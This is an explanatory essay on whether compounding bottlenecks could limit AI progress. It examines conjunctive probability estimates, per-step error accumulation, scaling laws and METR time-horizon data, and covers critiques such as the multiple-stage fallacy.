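# Could compounding technical bottlenecks cap AI capabilities?

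## What does the argument claim, and what would count as a ceiling?

Large language models are programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. For several years they have improved fairly steadily on the broad measures that researchers track, while the computing power used to train them (compute) has grown several-fold each year. Whether that pace can last is one of the main disputes about the future of AI. Some people expect progress to continue because it has been so steady, while others expect it to slow or stop because of what it has depended on.

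The strongest version of the sceptics' case is that AI progress depends on many things going right. Developers need chips, electricity, training data that they can find or produce, better training methods, systems that work reliably over long tasks, and continued investment. Any of these can stall, and success in one does not make up for failure in another, so each added requirement makes it more likely that something essential will fail. Charts of past progress cover only years in which nothing essential failed. They may therefore be a poor guide to the future, and AI could slow or stop well short of what the trends predict.

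Scaling optimists, who expect measured capability trends to continue for years as inputs grow and methods improve, reply that there were potential obstacles in every year on record, and measured capabilities rose anyway. They argue that the trend therefore already reflects the usual difficulty of overcoming obstacles, so a new list of them is not by itself a reason to expect progress to slow. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says that progress has so far overtaken every predicted plateau, but that one could still come.

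### An early version of the case

In 2023, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang combined many of the obstacles into one argument in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient. Their argument is about economic growth, which has never exceeded a trend rate of 3% a year per person in the world's leading economy. Its central idea comes from the economist William Baumol. If an economy produces only think-pieces and buildings, and AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, because think-pieces can't replace buildings. Similarly, if AI summarises papers but people still have to pipette fluids, the pipetting limits how fast research can go.

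Ramani and Wang then covered robotics, causal reasoning, data, the cost of compute, unwritten human know-how, regulation and public resistance. They argued for considering these hurdles together, because solving all of them is "a combinatorially harder problem" than solving some. They also acknowledged that breakthroughs might come at any time.

Parts of the essay have aged badly. It quoted an industry analyst's view that another tenfold increase in compute would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and was "not practical". In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported announced data-centre investments of that size. The essay also presented it as significant that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 for some time, but OpenAI released the model in August 2025. These developments don't affect the essay's underlying logic, but they show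 how quickly a particular item on such a list can go out of date.

### Four arguments under one name

"Compounding bottlenecks" covers at least four different arguments, and people slide between them without noticing.

According to the conjunctive argument, advanced AI requires many uncertain steps to all succeed, so it is improbable by any particular date. The product of many probabilities is small even when each one looks high. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, for instance, multiplied the probabilities of ten such steps and put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%.

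The error argument concerns a single task. A system that gets each step right 99 times in 100 will finish a hundred-step task only 37% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and never corrected. If this argument is right, AI systems won't be able to complete long projects until their error rate per step falls a great deal.

The scarce-input argument, the one about think-pieces and buildings, is that some inputs are complementary, meaning they cannot easily replace each other, so the scarcer one limits output. If this argument is right, progress eventually slows to the pace of the slowest-growing input that nothing can replace.

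The extrapolation argument is that a curve can fit past data well and still provide almost no information about the distant future, because very different trajectories can look the same in their early years. If this argument is right, the charts cannot support a confident forecast of either continued growth or a stop.

Each of these arguments could fail without the others failing. A shortage of electricity has no bearing on whether errors accumulate within a task, and a good reply to the ten-step calculation doesn't affect the scarce-input argument. "Compounding" also means something different in each. Probabilities multiply in the conjunctive argument and success rates multiply in the error argument, but nothing multiplies when inputs are scarce. The scarcest input sets the limit, however plentiful the others are. Ramani and Wang moved from Baumol's economy to "combinatorially harder" as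 if they were the same point, but they are separate claims that need separate evidence.

### What the trend lines measure

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the compute spent on it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) established the pattern for language models. A basic form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, is

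$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the error on unseen text, $C$ is compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that the error approaches, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Take $\alpha = 0.05$ as an illustration. Ten times the compute then removes about 11% of the error above the floor, and removing half of it takes about a million times the compute. The returns are steady and expensive. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model, since different experimental conditions give different slopes. The floor is also easy to misread. It is a floor on error in predicting text, some of which nobody could predict, and the formula contains no term for what a model can do. A floor under the error is not yet a ceiling on capability.

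Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that each year hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Their figure for algorithms is close to that in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year.

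Multiplying the factors makes them look independent, but they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that improvements that help equally at every scale account for only about a tenth of the total efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute. Gains that depend on scale need continued investment in compute, so if hardware growth stopped, algorithmic progress would slow too. A single number also cannot separate two effects of better algorithms, which may do more to reduce the compute needed for what AI can already do than to extend what it can do. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, acknowledges this weakness but still uses the concept.

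A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The best-known series is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon was around 2 hours and 17 minutes, which refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model worked. GPT-5 could not do every task of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with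 clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single score. Harder benchmarks count for more. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has 162.5. Because the scale is linear, that gain of 12.5 points over GPT-5 should be about as impressive as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to OpenAI's o1, which has 142.7. Epoch AI points out that the index has no maximum score. This matters here because scores on a single benchmark flatten near 100% when few problems are left to solve, which is not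 evidence of a limit in the models.

### Ceiling, plateau and slowdown

A ceiling is a level of capability that a given approach cannot pass, however long or hard anyone pursues it. A plateau is a stretch of little or no progress that ends when a new method or resource arrives. A slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate of progress, though progress continues.

Suppose that the longest task an AI system can complete takes a person one hour, and that this length doubles every year. The figures below are invented. In every row except the first, bottlenecks start to affect progress after year two.

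| | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 4 hours | 32 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Slowdown: each doubling now takes two years | 4 hours | 11 hours | 64 hours |
| Plateau: no progress until year 6, then yearly doubling again | 4 hours | 4 hours | 64 hours |
| Ceiling at 8 hours: half the remaining gap closes each year | 4 hours | 7.5 hours | 8 hours |

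After two years the rows are identical. After five, the plateau looks worse than the ceiling, and only in year ten does the ceiling show up as the worse of the two. The original trend would have reached 64 hours in year six, while the slowdown and the plateau both get there in year ten, four years late. Both eventually reach 1,024 hours, the plateau in year 14 and the slowdown in year 18, but the ceiling never does. For a related reason, METR doesn't fit an S-curve (growth that looks exponential at first, then flattens towards a limit) to its own data. With only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the measurements produce very different limits.

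Most arguments for compounding bottlenecks, if sound, support one of the middle rows. A low probability of success by 2043 is compatible with success in 2060. Longer tasks become possible as error rates fall, and an input can keep growing even if it grows slowly. The bottom row also requires at least one obstacle to have no workaround, a premise that people rarely defend separately.

To defend the claim that AI capabilities have a ceiling, one would need to explain why models can't pass it. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, illustrates this in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). A taller tower brings you closer to the moon, and a hot-air balloon closer still, but physics explains why neither will get you there. Carlini writes that no comparable law is known for language models. There are only limits that people believed in, and models have since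 passed several of them. Around 2021, he was himself fairly sure that next-word prediction could not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. Even a real physical limit may constrain progress less than it seems to, because it may apply to only one technology. Nobody could have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but engineers got past that limit by switching to transistors.

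Test results show a similar pattern. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports a stable ceiling for some tasks that depends on model size, but in mathematics the apparent ceiling kept moving as newer models came out. Ceilings for a fixed size or recipe are therefore real and ordinary. The claim that AI as such has a ceiling is much stronger, because that ceiling would have to hold through every change of size and recipe. Genewein and colleagues expect radically new methods to appear precisely when current ones hit a ceiling, though they say such shifts are nearly impossible to forecast.

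That weakens the optimists' case too. Past workarounds don't guarantee future ones, and a plateau can last for decades even when no law of physics requires it. Carlini's example is NASA, whose share of the US federal budget rose about fortyfold in its first seven years and then halved within another five. People walked on the moon from 1969 to 1972, and when he wrote, more than fifty years later, nobody had gone back. Carlini still suspects that something fundamental will limit language models, but admits he has no idea what.

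### How far apart the experts are

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, sorts expert opinion into three camps. Language models largely drafted the report under human direction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

- Scaling maximalists expect AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, from more compute and AI-assisted research.
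- Paradigm-shift advocates think current methods are insufficient alone and give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. In the terms above, they predict a ceiling for today's approach and at most a plateau for AI.
- Economic sceptics may accept early dates for the technology and still expect the economy to change slowly.

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median date for a 50% chance was 2116.

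Bengio and colleagues, who wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, find little consensus about the years to 2030. They think the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by then without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data, and they still regard everything from stagnation to dramatic acceleration as plausible. Their range comes from four scenarios that Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, developed for the OECD, each with a historical parallel:

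- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. In 2030 AI does tasks that take people hours, unreliably and with a lot of help.
- Progress slows, like the discovery of antibiotics after its golden era, and AI becomes a useful assistant.
- Progress continues, like the decades of doubling in computer chips, and AI completes many professional tasks that take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, as DNA sequencing did, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

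In the stall scenario, progress hits limits at some point after 2025. No stall was visible by mid-2026, as the best score in Epoch AI's table rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. Six months of data cannot rule out a stall that starts in 2028, and if one did start then, nobody could tell from the charts in 2030 whether it was a plateau or a ceiling.

Bengio and colleagues also list gaps in the evidence. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a given capability will appear or when extra inputs will stop helping, and they have a poor understanding of how benchmark scores relate to performance in real work. They have little data on physical and financial constraints, including whether enough training data will exist beyond 2030 and whether energy, chip production and capital can keep up. The feedback from AI doing AI research is the least understood, including how much human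 oversight such research would need and whether slow, large experiments would hold it back.

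## If progress needs many uncertain steps, how likely are they all to succeed?

The conjunctive argument is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. Its best-known version for AI is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest on the future of AI run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The paper stresses that this is a high bar. A superhuman system that costs too much to run would not meet it, and neither would a cheap system with gaps in what it can do. The paper lists ten events that must all happen by 2043 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier events on the list have happened.

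| Event | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
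| Delays that AI itself causes do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The multiplication follows the chain rule of probability:

$$P(A_1, \dots, A_{10}) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_{10} \mid A_1, \dots, A_9)$$

where $P(A_2 \mid A_1)$ means the probability of the second event given the first. The rule is true by definition and holds whether or not the events are independent. If 0.4% is wrong, the fault lies in the list of events or in the ten estimates.

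The five events about technology and production alone bring the total down to 1.1%. The 38% chance of avoiding all five possible derailments then lowers it to 0.4%. The 16% estimate for running costs has the largest effect of any single number. If that event were certain, the total would be 2.5%.

### Which estimates look different in 2026

The 16% now looks too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared computers with the human brain and concluded that hardware and software together would have to become at least 100,000 times as cost-efficient as they were in 2023, or as the brain is. Reaching that by 2043 takes a gain of about 1.8-fold a year for twenty years. Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly gains of 1.5-fold for hardware per dollar and threefold for algorithms. Together these make 4.5-fold a year, enough for a 100,000-fold gain in under eight years. Those rates mostly describe training,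 and the cost of running a model may not fall as fast, but progress could be much slower than 4.5-fold a year and still meet the 2043 deadline.

The comparison with the brain was already open to doubt in 2023. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic pointed out that if its figure for the brain's computation were a fair guide, matching human vision should have taken millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used. But models already matched people on a range of visual tests.

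The 60% estimate for algorithms also looks low. When the paper came out, one of its authors thought the necessary algorithms clearly didn't exist yet, and he was puzzled that some readers thought they might. Models now complete software tasks that take people hours. That doesn't settle whether the algorithms exist, but it makes his confidence harder to share.

The evidence on learning (40%) is more mixed. A program can learn Go by playing millions of games against itself, but it has to learn driving on real roads, because simulations are imperfect and feedback is hard to get. The same author struggled to imagine a system becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on huge numbers of children in parallel. Software is more like Go, because a computer can often check whether the program works. The rapid gains METR measured were on tasks of that kind, so they are weak evidence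 about skills such as teaching swimming.

They are even less informative about robots (60%). The author's evidence was that many people would gladly operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly anyone hires them to do it. If today's robots aren't useful even with a human controlling them, the problem is probably their bodies, and better software won't be enough to fix it.

The 46% estimate for chips and power looks somewhat low given the data-centre investments announced since, though shortages are a separate question. The derailment estimates have barely changed. If the risks are spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first three years without a derailment raises the chance of avoiding all five derailments from 38% to about 44%.

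Suppose, as an illustration, that someone in 2026 assigns probabilities of 90% to algorithms, 80% to learning, 60% to running costs, 60% to robots and 80% to chips and power. Including the 44% chance of avoiding derailments, these multiply to 9%, more than twenty times the original estimate. Transformative AGI by 2043 would still be unlikely, mainly because the definition requires AI to do nearly all work, including physical work, as cheaply as people do.

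### How routes and shared causes change the product

If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of success, all ten will succeed about 11% of the time, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$. The chance rises to 35% if each step has a 90% chance, and to 74% at 97%. Small differences in the odds of each step therefore change the result a lot, and few people can judge whether a technical problem has a 90% or a 97% chance of being solved.

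Alternative routes matter just as much. If each step with an 80% chance of success has a second, independent route that is equally likely to work, the step fails only when both routes fail, which happens 4% of the time. Each step then has a 96% chance of success, and all ten succeed 66% of the time, even though no single route has become more reliable. Real alternatives often need the same chips, money or people, so they are rarely fully independent and the gain is usually smaller.

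Shared causes are harder to spot. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is easier than it looks, in which case each step succeeds 95% of the time, and an even chance that it is harder, in which case each succeeds 65% of the time. Each step taken alone still has an 80% chance. The probability that all ten succeed is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95^{10}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.65^{10}) \approx 0.31$$

or nearly three times the figure for independent steps. The conditional probabilities explain the difference. Before anything has happened, the first step has an 80% chance. After nine successes the research is almost certainly of the easier kind, so the tenth step has a 94% chance. Anyone who multiplies the rising probabilities gets 31%, and anyone who writes 80% on every line gets 11%. If a single cause decided everything, the answer would be 80% however long the list was.

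One of the authors defended the low total by arguing that it came from being uncertain about each event, and that critics who gave high probabilities were the more confident side. That is right if the uncertainties are separate. But much of anyone's uncertainty about AI is about how hard the whole problem is, and most of the steps share that uncertainty. If the chance of each step stays fixed, more shared uncertainty makes it *more* likely that they all succeed.

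Dependence between steps can also lower the odds that they all succeed. If algorithms for AGI arrive only in 2038, five years remain for training the systems and building the robots. The same author argued that slow training becomes a bigger obstacle the later the algorithms arrive.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to what he saw as a common mistake in such calculations. One of his examples was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail, though Trump went on to win it. Another was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman quoted Yudkowsky's criticisms and answered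 them one by one.

#### Probabilities that ignore earlier successes

Yudkowsky's main objection is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. They should estimate each later step's probability in a world where every earlier step has succeeded, which may be very different from today's. Kaufman replied that his estimates did assume this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates also assume it, so the objection, taken literally, doesn't apply to their paper. One of them told critics that their 46% forecast for chip production would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded.

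Yudkowsky also had a subtler version. Even people who know the rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one would. Kaufman accepted this as a real weakness of the method. The critics of the 2043 estimate found several places where it seems to apply:

- The 70% for war depends heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where much of the world's chip production is. But by that line of the table, chip production has already grown massively, and much of the growth might be elsewhere. One of the authors called this a great criticism and said that they might have relied too much on today's distribution of production.
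- Strict regulation would probably slow algorithms and hardware as well. If both have succeeded, strict regulation is less likely than it looks from today.
- The authors put the chance of a depression within twenty years at about 10%, close to the historical rate. A critic thought it should be far lower in a world where AI is already doing a large share of the work. He also found no sign that past financial crises had slowed research papers, patents or the growth of AI models.
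- If the algorithms for AGI exist, even an expensive version could help to improve chips and software, which makes 16% for running costs look too low.

The author had a serious answer to the last of these objections. The computing power that the first AGI needs has to exist before that AGI can help build it. Less capable systems would come first, but he doubted that they would speed things up enormously. If AI did half the work at OpenAI, which he thought had about 400 employees, the company would have the output of 800 people but would still be limited by how many chips it had for experiments. This claim about research bottlenecks needs its own evidence, and the other three objections don't depend on it.

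Another critic argued that if the first five events have only about a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the rare cases where they do happen, they will mostly happen just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or pandemic to interfere. The author replied that each derailment figure is the chance that no such shock delays a world that was otherwise on course, not the chance that none follows the first five events. This makes the calculation coherent, but it also means that the first five estimates describe a world with no major shocks, which raises the question of why the table includes only bad shocks.

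#### Routes left off the list

Yudkowsky also argues that people treat stages as necessary when there are ways around them. Kaufman looked for alternatives for cryonics and found none that he thought had a meaningful chance, so it was reasonable for him to simply multiply the probabilities of the stages. AI offers more alternatives than cryonics does.

One critic proposed adding three lucky shocks to balance the unlucky ones: an international race to build AGI, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive AGI, and an economic boom that increases funding for the field. If each has a 5% chance of putting an off-course world back on course, the probability that at least one does so is about 14%. Nearly all worlds are off course in the original calculation, so the overall probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance for each shock, it still rises to around 3%. One author agreed that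 they had not given such scenarios any explicit probability, and that doing so would produce much higher numbers.

The 14% is generous, as the critic himself partly recognised. If the world is not on track, it may be decades behind, and a single boom or race might not close the gap. A war can also far more easily set back a project that has no time to spare. But the comparison shows how fragile a figure below 1% is, because any neglected route with even a few per cent chance of working is more likely to succeed than the full list of steps.

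A deeper objection is that several of the ten events aren't separate requirements, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and a more capable AI could get useful work out of cruder robots. The critic who had raised the point about human vision compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. For symmetrical quantities, the correct answer is one in two, but the method gives one in 32. Careful conditioning doesn't fix this, because the method still requires every event to happen.

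The author rejected the comparison and pointed to his conditional probabilities, which doesn't really answer the objection. The objection applies to only part of the list, though. Algorithms, running costs and chips can clearly offset one another. Robots are less replaceable under this definition, because someone or something still has to do physical work such as plumbing. Alternatives to robots would matter far more if the outcome were AI that can do nearly all desk work.

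#### Stages without limit

Finally, Yudkowsky warned that people avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each stage between 50% and 90%, a long enough list will make anything look impossible, and someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages. Splitting a stage shouldn't change its overall probability. If a stage with a 50% chance is divided into five equally likely parts, each part needs a chance of about 87%. Giving each part 80% instead lowers the chance of the whole stage to 33%, even though nothing new has been learned.

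Kaufman admits this happened in his own first attempt, where several categories of "other" added up to a 75% chance of failure for unspecified reasons. He suggests checking that the parts agree with one's view of the whole. He also says he wasn't a motivated sceptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the 2043 paper. The five derailments, which look like padding, together lower the estimate by a factor of only about two and a half. Even with no serious risk of war or regulation, the estimate would be 1.1%. It is low mainly because of specific claims about running costs, learning and chips, each of which readers can dispute directly. The 16% figure, which matters most, is far from a safe, middling guess.

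Kaufman thought that two examples were too few to show that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages fails in general, and pointed out that businesses use the method all the time. A shop can estimate what share of visitors will look at an item, what share of those will put it in the basket, and what share of those will pay. Multiplying the three rates predicts sales fairly well. But the shop can measure each rate from thousands of visitors, and nobody has a sample of civilisations that tried to invent AGI. For a one-off outcome, the method is more useful for finding out where people disagree than for producing a precise probability.

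So the estimate doesn't contain a simple mathematical error, but it probably should have been several times higher even on the evidence of 2023. Adding lucky shocks, or using the higher 2026 estimates in the earlier illustration, raises it to between 3% and 15%. With a probability in that range, it is reasonable to doubt this particular outcome by 2043, but not to be very confident that AI will stop improving.

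### Why failed steps usually cause delay

Multiplying the steps' probabilities together estimates the chance that all of them will be finished by a given date. In practice, people usually try again when a step fails, so it often makes more sense to estimate how long the steps will take.

Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which can start only when the one before it is finished. Each takes a year on average, the chance of finishing is the same in any month however long the work has already gone on, and the waits are independent. These are exponential waiting times, with a mean of one year and a variance of one. Both means and variances add up:

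$$\text{mean} = 10 \text{ years}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.2 \text{ years}$$

The project has only a 3% chance of being finished within five years, but the chance rises to 54% within ten years, 93% within fifteen and more than 99% within twenty. A sceptic would be right to call the project a long shot if the deadline were five years, but the same ten steps are almost sure to succeed within twenty, although none of them has become easier.

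If people can attempt all ten steps at once, the project takes as long as the slowest step, which averages 2.9 years. In AI development, only some steps can overlap. Engineers can work on robots and chips at the same time, but they can't train a system with algorithms that don't exist yet.

Real steps also differ in how long they take. If nine steps take a year each on average and a tenth takes thirty, the mean for the whole sequence is 39 years and the standard deviation is about 30. The number of steps then hardly matters, because the forecast depends almost entirely on the difficult one. A sceptic would make a better argument by identifying one such step than by listing ten ordinary ones.

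Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used their framework to estimate the probability by 2100, and got 41%, compared with 0.4% by 2043. With ten events, 0.4% requires an average probability of about 58% each (a geometric average), and 41% requires about 91%. The extra 57 years account for the difference. One of them told critics that he was very bullish on AI progress, and that they would have given a higher probability to a less demanding outcome, such as AI that more than doubled the world economy. So the most quoted conjunctive estimate comes from people who expected AI to become far more powerful over the coming decades.

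Waiting times also support the scaling optimists' reply that the trend already reflects the usual obstacles. If the next ten steps take about as long as previous ones did, the trend will continue. The sceptic has to argue that future steps will be slower than past ones, and counting the steps cannot establish that.

### What would turn a step into a ceiling

Even a step with no way around it imposes a ceiling only if there is a real chance that repeated attempts will never succeed. With a constant 10% chance each year, a step has an 88% chance of success within twenty years and will almost certainly succeed eventually. If the chance instead starts at 10% and halves every year, the probability that the step never succeeds is about 81%. In general, if $p_k$ is the chance of success in year $k$, given that all earlier attempts have failed, and no single year makes success certain, permanent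 failure is possible only if the sum $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + \dots$ is finite. A law of nature can make every term zero. A lack of funding can have a similar effect for a long time, if investors lose interest after each failure and fewer people try again. But that limit is a plateau rather than a ceiling, because a later generation could regain interest and resume the work.

The step must also concern capability itself. An AI that outperforms people at every task but costs $100 an hour would fail the test in the 2043 paper, and so would one that regulators kept off the market. Neither case shows a limit on what AI can do. Wars, pandemics and depressions can delay research, or end it if severe enough, but they don't stop a particular method from working.

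Of the ten events, only a failure to invent the algorithms could be a ceiling in the full sense. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of that failure at 40%, but one of them explained to a critic that this is the chance that by 2043 nobody has algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. The 40% therefore includes cases where people find them later, even in 2044, so it is not the probability of a lasting ceiling.

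## Do small error rates limit the length of task an AI can finish?

The error argument multiplies probabilities too, but within a single piece of work. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Let $e$ be the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

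$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun argues that the chance of an answer being correct shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer, because each token has some chance $e$ of introducing an error. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he told his audience in September 2025 that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Training can make $e$ smaller, but on this argument answers would still fail once they got long enough.

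The same formula applies to the steps of any task, with $p = 1 - e$ as the chance that a step succeeds.

| Success rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The algebra is sound, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the system can never recover from an error. The last is the most doubtful. A model can make an error halfway through a long calculation, correct it and still reach the right result. Such an error never took the answer outside the set of correct answers, so it shouldn't count towards $e$. The formula should use the rate of uncorrected errors,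 which may be far lower than the overall error rate.

Economists use a similar model for production. Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993 takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, making something requires $n$ tasks, the quality $q_i$ of each lies between 0 and 1, and output is

$$Y = B\,q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

where $B$ is the output if every task goes perfectly. If any one task fails completely, the output is zero. With ten tasks, perfecting one that has a quality of 0.9 adds 4% of the possible output if the other nine are also at 0.9, but 9% if they are at 0.99. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the conclusion that the economist David Autor drew from this for automation: when machines make some steps more reliable, the human steps that remain become more valuable.

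The O-ring model also describes work that people do without AI. People make mistakes and still build aircraft, because they divide the work and check it along the way. An AI's success therefore depends on how many steps it takes between checks, and a firm can choose that number. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models how a firm would divide a sequence of steps between people and AI. In the model, the cheapest arrangement can give AI a run of neighbouring steps, even some that people do better. An AI with a 1% error rate per step would get through ten steps about 90% of the time, so it could be useful long before anyone could trust it with a thousand.

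### Ord's half-life model

METR's time horizons made it possible to test the idea on whole tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work through a task, has the same chance of failing in each minute of work the task would take a human. This constant hazard rate, which also describes radioactive decay, would give each agent a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon.

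If the hazard rate is $\lambda$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant. The longest task that the agent completes with probability $p$ is therefore $T_p = -\ln p / \lambda$. Dividing this by the same expression for 50% removes $\lambda$:

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}, \qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{0.223}{0.693} \approx 0.32, \qquad \frac{T_{99}}{T_{50}} = \frac{0.01005}{0.693} \approx 0.0145$$

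An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by ten.

Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days.

It also implies a delay rather than a ceiling. If the hazard rate keeps halving, the horizon at every success rate keeps doubling, and the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. The delay is roughly three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time Ord used, or two years if horizons double every four months.

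### Why the 80% horizon is shorter than the model predicts

The measured gap between 50% and 80% horizons is wider than Ord's model predicts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a much wider gap for that model on METR's older set of tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, METR's tasks were too short to give more than a lower bound on the 50% horizon, and Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives the 80% figure.

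| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's model | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older tasks) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at most 0.19 |

Under Ord's model, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Estimates for a single model are noisy, but all three ratios fall below 0.32.

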